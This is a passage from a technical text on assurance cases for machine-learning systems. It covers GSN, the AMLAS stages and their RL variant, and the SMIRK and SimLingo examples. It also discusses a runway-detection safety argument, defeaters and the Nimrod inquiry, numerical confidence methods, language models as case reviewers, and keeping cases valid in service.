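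A case also needs *context*, which specifies what the claim covers, such as the software version and the permitted weather. An *assumption* is a statement the team relies on without supporting it in the case. Turning a difficult claim into an assumption makes a case look stronger without adding evidence, so a reviewer should read the assumptions early.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the team broke a goal into smaller ones. Circles contain solutions, which are references to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications appear beside the goals and strategies they apply to.

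Suppose the top goal is "The drone will stay inside the test field." Its context is a map of the field and a wind limit of 10 metres per second. The strategy is to argue separately about noticing the boundary and stopping before it, which gives two smaller goals:

- "The monitor triggers at least 30 metres from the boundary." The solution is a comparison of the monitor's readings with surveyed points.
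- "The drone can stop within 20 metres." The solution is a record of braking tests.

The case assumes satellite navigation works everywhere in the field. If the team had no braking tests yet, it would mark the second goal as undeveloped by drawing a small diamond under it.

The diagram makes missing evidence easy to find, but weak evidence is harder to see. For example, braking tests would fill the same circle whether they were run in still air or in the strongest permitted wind.

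Teams often start from a *pattern*, an argument with blanks for the details of their system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known set of patterns for learned components belongs to AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, which run alongside development, and a failure in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The table follows the 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues:

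| Stage | Claim that it supports | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements preserve the intent of those safety requirements | Machine-learning safety requirements, and the results of validating them |
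| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data requirements, and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it passes their own tests | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers did not use | Verification results, and a justification of the verification data |
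| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system | A log of deployment assumptions, a platform validation report and integration test results |

AMLAS covers one learned component, not the whole machine, and it was written mainly for models that finish learning from labelled examples before release. The stage 1 pattern assumes that the system's safety engineers have allocated the right requirements to the component. If they overlooked a hazard, a team could complete all six stages without finding it.

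Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. In stage 1, the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of images, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures need the same care as the runway rates. If the developers pool the images of all signs, a 95% detection rate could mean that the detector misses each sign in one image out of 20, or that it misses one sign in 20 in every image. In the second case, the car would drive past the missed sign. At ten images a second, a 1% false-detection rate would produce an imaginary stop sign every ten seconds on average. The car therefore also depends on the software that combines detections over time.

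In stage 2, the example replaces the three requirements with a single score, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. A good result on one of these can hide a poor result on another, so the developers must show that a detector with the required score also meets the original three requirements. The detector must achieve the score across six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, partly hidden signs and damaged signs.

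Stage 3 requires images of every possible combination of these conditions. The levels listed for each condition give 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the United Kingdom, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not use. They also add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the dataset.

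In stage 4, the developers choose an established detector design and record their reasons. Several trained versions meet the requirements, so the developers select one by weighing missed signs against false detections. In stage 5, a separate team adds difficult images, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light, and increases artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90. In stage 6, the model has to run on a lighter software library that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware.

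The example shows how to fill in the patterns, but it isn't evidence that AMLAS leads to safer detectors, because its fog curve is an illustration and no car used the detector. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method. They list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data criteria.

The 2025 journal version of the guidance changes the deployment stage the most. SMIRK, an assurance case that follows the 2021 guidance, has 34 artefacts, and its deployment stage consists mainly of integration tests and a log of the model's errors. The 2025 version has 36 artefacts. Under it, the team records its assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs in service, and checks the real platform against them. The 2025 version also adds a claim that the operator will manage any violation of those assumptions acceptably, which requires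 monitors that match the description of the operating environment.

This gives a runtime monitor a specific role in the argument. The runway ODD monitor could support that claim for position and attitude, but not for weather. The OOD and OMS monitors derive their limits from training data, so each would need much the same evidence about its data and verification as the detector.

### The version for reinforcement learning

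*AMLAS-RL* adapts the method to reinforcement learning. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) proposes the similarly named *AMLAS-r* for arguing that a component stays reliable when its surroundings change, for example through frost or dimmer light.

A reinforcement learner produces its own data as it acts, so a fixed set of labelled examples does not suit it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three datasets in stage 3 of AMLAS with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The four AMLAS data criteria (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) apply instead to the simulator and to how training explores it. The stage 6 error log must record sequences of actions, because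 a single action may look harmless.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The results were:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
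| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests and failed the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3. The failure is a good argument for independent verification, but the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 missions, a measured rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%. The zone requirement sets a limit for each mission, while the table gives averages. An average above 20 steps proves that some missions broke the limit, but some could also have broken it when the average was 15.5.

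The paper's formulas also contain mistakes. The formula for reaching the goal uses the code that stands for a collision, and a double minus sign turns collision penalties into rewards. The results suggest the software was correct, but a reviewer would have to check that before accepting the case.

### SMIRK: a complete case for a simulated car

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the software, data and safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method outside the York team. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

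The operational design domain (ODD) was kept as small as possible: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The assurance case still required 34 artefacts.

SMIRK brakes only after several checks agree. First, a radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. The monitor, which the researchers call a safety cage, then checks the image using an autoencoder that compares it with the training data and a few fixed rules, such as that pedestrians cannot float above the ground.

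This monitor can prevent braking but cannot start it because, according to the hazard analysis, the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but has no chance to counteract hard braking for a harmless object. False alarms from the monitor are therefore dangerous in a different way from those in the runway system. If the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the car does not brake, and the researchers' rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" prevents later images from correcting the mistake. The design makes sense with an attentive driver but would be much harder to defend in a driverless car.

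The requirements for the pedestrian detector include:

- at least 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres;
- at most 0.1% false detections per image;
- a position within 50 centimetres of the true one;
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian missed in more than one image.

The last requirement is the most useful for safety because it limits runs of errors.

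The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three human figures and kept others for testing, including a child and a construction worker. Engineers from another company ran the verification. For the tests of the whole braking system, there were 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance with pedestrians and 324 with shapes. The team chose 25 pedestrian combinations and 13 shape combinations so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. It then repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

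Testing every pair finds faults efficiently, but it cannot establish a failure rate. Even if the 25 pedestrian tests were random and all succeeded, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 11%. Four of the 25 used a pedestrian figure from the training data, so they reveal little about how SMIRK handles unfamiliar people.

The weakest branch of the assurance case concerns braking for things that are not pedestrians. A car on a country road may encounter deer, bins and blowing plastic bags, but the evidence covers only five geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using synthetic data especially limits the value of these negative examples. The case also does not cover real camera images, dirt on the lens, or people sitting or lying on the road.

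### SimLingo: arguing about instructions

SimLingo is a driving system built on a vision-language-action model, so it can take instructions from a passenger. Yu and colleagues wrote two GSN patterns for such systems, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern without being useful.

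The researchers listed nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. For each, they worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should follow from a safe one, which ordinary hazard analysis doesn't cover. They then turned each situation into a goal, such as rejecting dangerous instructions while overtaking. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context limits this to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users behaving randomly.

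The nine situations mostly describe the car's own manoeuvre. Overtaking a lorry may be safe on an empty straight road and deadly before a bend, so the overtaking goal needs to be divided further by visibility and oncoming traffic before a test can show whether it is met. The method's final step is to search the system's existing documents for evidence to support each remaining goal. This can encourage a team to settle for whatever evidence it already has. A safer procedure would state the required test and pass mark before anyone looks for results.

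Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, so the assurance case is still an outline. They leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, and mismatches between the camera image and the text, for later work.

### A case for the runway monitors

A case for the runway system should cover one stated operation, because "the monitors make landing safe" is too broad to support. The numbers in this top goal are illustrative:

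> In the operation described below, at most two landings in 10 million involve either the aircraft following a dangerously wrong runway box or the failure of a go-around that the monitors triggered.

The *operation* is an approach in clear daylight to a runway with standard markings. The camera guides the aircraft from 3 nautical miles to half a nautical mile before the runway, and the pilot then lands by eye. The pilot takes over about 48 metres up, with 13 seconds left to fly, so the aircraft doesn't rely on the camera in the last few seconds, when a go-around might come too late.

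The ODD of Dario and colleagues also requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway. At 3 nautical miles, a cone of 4 degrees extends about 390 metres to each side, so the operation must exclude airports with parallel runways closer together than that.

The *strategy* is to divide the permitted risk among the ways in which the system can fail. Let e be the share of approaches with a dangerous detector error, m the share of those errors that the monitors miss, a the share of approaches with a false alarm, and f the share of triggered go-arounds that fail. Then

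P(danger) ≤ em + (e + a)f.

The first term covers missed errors, and the second covers go-arounds, including unnecessary ones. With e = 1 in 1,000 and m = 1 in 10,000, missed errors use up half the permitted risk. If a is also 1 in 1,000, at most one triggered go-around in 20,000 may fail.

| Subclaim | Existing evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Detector errors:* at most 1 approach in 1,000 has a dangerous error | 20.2% of synthetic images wrong; no count per approach | Unsupported |
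| *Detection:* the monitors miss at most 1 dangerous error in 10,000 | About half of the errors missed | Unsupported, and the evidence points the other way |
| *False alarms:* at most 1 approach in 1,000 has an unnecessary go-around | 39% of correct boxes rejected | Unsupported, and the evidence points the other way |
| *Timing:* the monitors reject a bad box within 0.5 seconds | A small, fast detector, but no timing on a flight computer | Unsupported |
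| *Fallback:* at most 1 triggered go-around in 20,000 fails | Pilots already train for go-arounds, which do not need the camera; nobody has tested one that these monitors triggered | Partly supported |
| *Independence:* no single fault or condition defeats both detector and monitors | The ODD monitor uses separate sensors, but the other two depend on the camera image | Partly supported |
| *Data, separation:* no test runway appeared in training or validation | Separate lists of runways | Supported |
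| *Data, realism:* the test images represent real landings | Synthetic images only | Unsupported |

If any branch is unsupported, so is the top goal, however strong the other branches are. The team could hide some gaps by turning unsupported claims into assumptions. For example, it could assume that the weather stays within limits, but none of the monitors reliably checks this. The claim should instead be a ninth subclaim, perhaps with airport weather reports as evidence.

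The formula also shows why false alarms belong in the safety argument. If the current monitors triggered a go-around on every approach, and one go-around in 20,000 failed, go-arounds alone would carry 500 times their share of the permitted risk.

The team could already support a different top goal: "Recording the monitors' decisions during ordinary landings does not endanger the aircraft." Its subclaims are that the equipment cannot send commands to the autopilot, does not disturb other systems and does not distract the crew. The team can support these with wiring diagrams, interference tests and a cockpit layout that adds no display. None of the subclaims depends on how well the monitors work, and the flights would supply real images for the larger case.

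### Two ways to argue for safety

A team can argue that the model is safe enough by itself, or that the monitor and fallback bound the harm when the model is wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note that assurance cases typically use claims about reliability to support claims about safety, and the model-based argument follows this route. It needs these premises:

- The requirement covers every kind of error that could cause harm.
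- The test conditions represent service, including the rare conditions where errors cluster.
- The number of tests is large enough for the permitted error rate.
- The model in service is the one that the team tested.

The monitor-based argument accepts that the model will sometimes fail, and needs different premises:

- The monitor catches enough of the errors that this model makes in service.
- It does so early enough for the fallback to succeed.
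- The fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor may trigger it.
- Whatever misleads the model does not also disable the monitor or the fallback.
- False alarms are rare enough that unnecessary fallbacks do not create more risk than they remove.

For the runway system, the monitor-based argument needs less testing only with the right kind of monitor, although people often choose the argument because they expect that saving. Without a monitor, the detector would need about 15 million approaches free of dangerous errors to support the limit of two in 10 million. If the team can only measure the monitor's miss rate, it needs the 30 million approaches that yield 30,000 detector errors, so the monitor saves no testing.

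The safety argument needs little evidence about the neural network when engineers can establish the monitor's coverage by analysis. A geofence's miss rate, for example, depends on a navigation sensor and a few lines of code. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this in AMLAS, where redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce what engineers have to show about the learned component. An authority might not grant that reduction, as the aviation rules illustrate.

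A monitor that checks image brightness or network activations does not reduce the team's work in this way, because the team has to argue that the monitor's data are representative and its error rate is low enough, just as the model-based argument requires for the model.

Even a rough second source of position would help the monitor-based argument for the runway system. A source accurate to 30 metres could not enforce a 10-metre limit, but it could catch a box drawn around the wrong runway or a road. The top goal would then have to allow smaller errors and rely on the pilot to correct them from half a nautical mile out. The team could test in a flight simulator whether pilots can do this.

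## Reviewing the assurance case and keeping it valid in service

The team that wrote an assurance case usually wants it to succeed, so the reviewer has to look for ways in which it could be wrong. The reviewer records each one as a *defeater*, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and the runway case is open to all of them:

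- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. The claim that the monitors miss at most 1 dangerous error in 10,000 already has one, because they missed about half of the errors in the experiment.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Someone may have drawn the "true" runway boxes carelessly, for example.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The test results may be accurate for synthetic images and still not carry over to real landings.

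Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss because everything written in the case can be true. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a method called iTest for isolating each step of an argument and checking whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether together they justify the conclusion. For example, a case might argue that the results hold for new runways because no test runway appeared in training. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if all the test runways lie in green countryside and the next customer flies to desert airports.

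The reviewer also compares the tested system and the test conditions with those in the claim. The runway detector discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.695, so its error rates no longer apply if the flight version uses another threshold. The experiment covered distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, but the aircraft in the example case stops using the camera at half a nautical mile. The average error rate over the whole range could be better or worse than the rate at the distances where the camera is used.

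Finally, the reviewer looks for assumptions that support several branches. One way is to cross out each assumption in turn and see which claims lose their support. In the runway case, crossing out "synthetic images resemble real ones" would remove support for the detector's error rate, the monitors' miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Shared assumptions are most harmful where two branches are meant to back each other up, because both can then fail together, as a detector and a monitor can when they share a camera.

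### Writing a defeater down

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. They propose a card that records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team will deal with it.

Their example is a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radio position reports, radar and a camera. The safety argument relied on the assumption that three sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and in two of eight test flights it started its evasive manoeuvre more than 1.5 seconds late. The remedy on the card is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. The card also lists cloud and radar clutter as causes, which the remedy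 doesn't address, so the defeater is still open. A reviewer can notice this quickly because the causes and the remedy are on the same page.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

A common criticism of assurance cases is that the team writes the conclusion first and then collects support for it. This invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The best-known example of a poor safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource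 Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

The Nimrod safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes passages that blame a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind, the 3/n rule would support only a rate below one in 100,000 hours. That bound is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner.

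According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that the inquiry criticised "paper safety" and advised that safety cases be succinct, proportionate and light on documents. That advice is hard to reconcile with current methods for learned components, since even the simulated braking system SMIRK needed a case with 34 artefacts.

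Independent review is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but it helps only if the reviewer examines the argument in detail and can refuse to accept it. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on Nimrod, and the inquiry held the company partly responsible.

A second remedy is to make the search for doubts part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires the team to look for defeaters and to write *counter-cases*, which argue that the system is unsafe. The team must resolve each defeater or accept it openly as a *residual doubt*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias among the doubts assessors should record about their own judgement.

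Assurance 2.0 also uses *confirmation measures*, which rate how strongly evidence supports a claim. One simple measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the runway monitors cause a false alarm on either 1 approach in 1,000, as claimed, or 1 in 50. The chance of ten approaches without a false alarm is 99% at the claimed rate and 82% at the higher rate, so this result would be only weak evidence for the claim. For 300 approaches without a false alarm, the chances are 74% and 0.2%, so that result would strongly support the claim. A team that calculates this before the test is less likely to overestimate how much ten approaches without a false alarm can show.

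A team can do all of this without properly examining its case. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Accepting residual doubts also requires judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. It leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds and, to complete the example, assumes that the remaining doubt is minor, which a real case would need to support with evidence.

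### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Direct evidence that careful assurance cases prevent accidents is scarce. Serious accidents are rare, and organisations that write careful cases probably differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing their accident rates would prove little. The Nimrod inquiry's view that a better case would have saved the aircraft is an informed judgement about one accident.

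The evidence is better on whether assurance cases help engineers find problems. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases. All of them used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant's company had already produced a safety case for each release of its product when it first searched for doubts. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 of them were not easy to fix.

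This suggests that searching for defeaters adds something to an ordinary safety case, but it is one person's account, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. When discussing why companies write safety cases, twelve participants mentioned compliance with a standard, regulation or contract. Only six said they had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system.

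Participants also complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Some worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the case would attract criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that an unsystematic search can itself suffer from confirmation bias, since reviewers find the kinds of problem they already know about.

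### Putting numbers on confidence

The conservative Bayesian method described earlier gives a confidence in one failure rate. Other methods try to calculate confidence in a whole argument:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baconian probability | A list of defeaters, marked resolved or unresolved | A count, such as "20 out of 21" | A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one |
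| Bayesian network | A probability for each piece of evidence and a strength for each link | One probability | 50% can mean balanced evidence or no evidence |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | A judgement, a confidence in it and several values for each link | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | Many inputs that are hard to justify |
| Subjective logic | Test counts or expert opinions for each element and link | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which convert to a probability distribution | Common ways of combining evidence assume independence |

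Subjective logic gives every claim an *opinion* made of three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, then

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. After 9 observations for a claim and 9 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.45 and uncertainty is 0.1. A single probability would be 50% in both cases and would not show the difference in uncertainty.

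*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation, assigning an opinion to each goal, assumption, piece of evidence and link. In the paper's example, a link passes on 95% of the belief in a true premise and leaves the rest uncertain. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, where belief ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, the top goal has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

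Reducing belief at each link is sensible because reasoning can fail even when the evidence is good. But this also makes the result depend on how finely the team divides the argument. At 95% per link, ten links would reduce belief from 1 to about 0.6, so a team could raise its score by merging steps, which would make the argument harder to check.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the developers run a monitor on 48 recorded detector errors and it catches all of them. The opinion that it catches such errors is then

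belief = 48/50 = 0.96, disbelief = 0, uncertainty = 2/50 = 0.04.

A second team repeats the test on the same 48 recordings and gets the same result. The case now contains two test reports, and someone combines them as independent evidence. Subjective logic calls this *cumulative fusion*. For opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂,

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) = 0.0768 / 0.0784 ≈ 0.98

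u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) = 0.0016 / 0.0784 ≈ 0.02

The uncertainty has halved, exactly as if the monitor had caught 96 different errors. By the 3/n rule, the highest miss rate consistent with the evidence would fall from about 6% to 3%, although nobody has tested any new errors. *Averaging fusion*, which is meant for dependent evidence, correctly leaves the opinion at 0.96 and 0.04 here, because the second report shows only that the first team ran the test properly.

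Partial overlap is harder to handle. If the second team had reused 24 recordings and added 24 new ones, there would be 72 different errors, and the correct uncertainty would be 2/74, or 0.027. Cumulative fusion would underestimate this uncertainty, and averaging would overestimate it. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often violate independence, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset, and they leave a full treatment for later work.

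### The objection of false precision

Of the 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence and only two had used it on a real system. One argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators are used to trusting numbers from engineers. Another doubted that experts can reliably turn their knowledge of a process into a figure.

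Applying these methods also takes considerable effort. One Bayesian method needs two numbers for each element of the argument, so a case with 500 elements needs about 1,000 numbers, few of which would come from measurements. Diemert and colleagues also cite Graydon and Holloway, who had little success reproducing the worked examples in published methods. Some of the results they did get were implausible.

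These objections are convincing reasons not to use a figure such as 0.74 to decide whether a system may carry passengers. No accident record shows how often cases with that score turn out to be wrong. The calculation is still useful for comparing parts of one case. If doubling the number of recorded errors barely changes the score for the top goal, while a small doubt about the simulator halves it, the team should validate the simulator first. That advice is sound if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the inputs, which is easy to check.

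### Language models as reviewers

A large assurance case can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models to review them. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases, for a lane management system, a self-driving car's trajectory prediction, a medical infusion pump and a messaging server.

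The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the Goal Structuring Notation standard: whether the evidence connects to the claims, whether the structure is free of errors, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the argument withstands criticism. The researchers used three kinds of instruction and repeated everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review for information, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

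Detailed instructions helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 (lower is better) with step-by-step instructions and an example review, compared with 2.92 for a plain request. Its output pointed out, for example, that the infusion pump case included a claim to prevent overdoses but no evidence for it. But the best average usefulness score for criticising the argument, the task that matters most for safety, was only 2.7.

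The models made several kinds of mistake:

- They referred to parts of the case that did not exist.
- They overlooked some claims that had no support, and some duplicate labels.
- Gemini confused two goals that were both labelled G3 and reported that neither had evidence, when one did.
- They complained about missing documents that the researchers had not given them.

The models also gave each case a quality score, but their agreement was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A team could therefore get a different verdict on the same case by switching models.

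All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study's other limitation still matters. The researchers had no list of the real flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found. A team that wants to rely on a model could plant known flaws, such as a test report for the wrong software version, in a copy of its own case and count how many the model catches.

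Language models can also propose defeaters for people to judge. In an earlier experiment described in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts agreed little on the quality of such proposals. The paper suggests scoring them automatically, but that requires a standard of quality, and the experts' disagreement shows that there isn't yet a reliable one. For now, the safest use is to have a model add defeaters to the list and a person decide which ones the team has resolved.

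### Changes that reopen the case

An approved case applies to one configuration in one set of conditions, so some changes that look minor to a software team reopen part of it. For the runway system:

| Change | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Hazard analysis, checks of old image labels, go-around tests | Detector error rate, limits and miss rates of the monitors, computing time if the network's size changed |
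| A new camera | Hazard analysis, limits on position and attitude | All rates measured on images, the image monitor's limits, tests with camera faults |
| A new region | Computing time, equipment tests, proofs of the monitor's code | Coverage of local runways and weather, error and miss rates there |
| A new monitor threshold | Detector error rate, go-around tests | Miss rate and false-alarm rate, on data not used to choose the threshold |

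The last row is the easiest to overlook because an engineer can change a threshold in seconds. Suppose an airline complains about false alarms, and an engineer loosens the threshold, raising the monitors' miss rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000. With one detector error per 1,000 approaches, missed errors alone would endanger 3 landings in 10 million, which is more than the 2 in 10 million that the example case allows from all causes.

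Lee and colleagues point out that a system owner may have no control over a supplier's updates to a large AI model. If a monitor sends images to such a model, an update could suddenly change the monitor's miss rate. The owner needs a contract that fixes the model's version, or a copy that only the owner can update.

Repeating the whole assurance process after every retraining would be slow and expensive, and could discourage a team from fixing a known weakness. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose reusing the parts of the case that a change does not affect. The idea comes from *transfer learning*, in which developers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only some layers. *Transfer assurance* has three stages:

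1. During development, the team derives monitors from the case's evidence and assumptions, much as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants a change, people who understand the case assess which claims are affected. They may restrict the system's use instead of retraining it.
3. If retraining is necessary, the team chooses a method that limits the rework, repeats the affected AMLAS activities, and updates the case and its monitors.

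Suppose the runway team adds images of desert airports. It has to justify the new images and their labels, but it can keep its earlier checks of the old ones. It also has to rerun the old tests, because changing a few layers can alter the network's output on any image, and a detector that improves in the desert may get worse over grass. Rerunning the tests takes little effort, although after enough updates the team will need new test images.

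The approach is still a proposal. Picardi and colleagues do not yet have a method for assuring a network that learns in steps, or guidance on when to gather data and when to restrict use. Until they do, the most reliable savings come from work that does not depend on the network's weights, such as hazard analysis and tests of the fallback.

### Measurements that show an assumption has failed

Nobody labels the images in service, so the system can't count its errors directly. Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect measurements. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its satellite navigation places it on a British motorway has probably misread something, though roadworks could be an exception. A humidity sensor can warn of fog, in which the sign reader performed badly during testing.

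Risk can rise even when the learned component performs as well as before. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and the safety case assumes that the machine meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, which means one error about every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every 5 hours, errors come about every 38 hours. Counting encounters can reveal the change, because 20 or more in 100 hours would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the assumption were still true.

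Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use such measurements in the confidence calculation. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones in the CARLA driving simulator. In testing, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%). In operation, an indicator covers ten images at a time and records a violation for each image in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones.

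Ordinary Bayesian updating would react slowly to failures, since ten failures added to thousands of earlier successes hardly change the average. The update therefore has two steps. The first combines the new observations with the old opinion, which reduces uncertainty. The second moves some belief directly to disbelief if there were violations. In the simulation, confidence dropped at once when the network missed several partly hidden cones, and confidence then recovered slowly.

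Lowering confidence quickly after a violation is sensible, but raising it between violations is less so. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never violate the indicator, so confidence in a claim based on 95.7% detection would keep rising. The method also treats each group of ten images as independent. At ten images a second, half an hour on an easy road produces 18,000 images and almost eliminates the uncertainty, even though the car may have passed only a few roadworks. The simulator supplies the true number of cones, which a real car would have to get from another sensor.

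*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to estimate a self-parking car's safety from current conditions such as light, rain and fog. Some of the safety limits come from simulation data, and people need to check them. One rule allows driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but forbids it when visibility is better, which is more likely an accident of the data than a fact about safety.

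### From a signal to an action

A team should decide how to respond to each signal before the system enters service, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The team can derive the thresholds from the claims in the assurance case. Suppose 100 aircraft each make six approaches a day with the runway system. At the permitted rate of one unnecessary go-around per 1,000 approaches, the fleet would average about 18 a month and have 30 or more in fewer than 1% of months.

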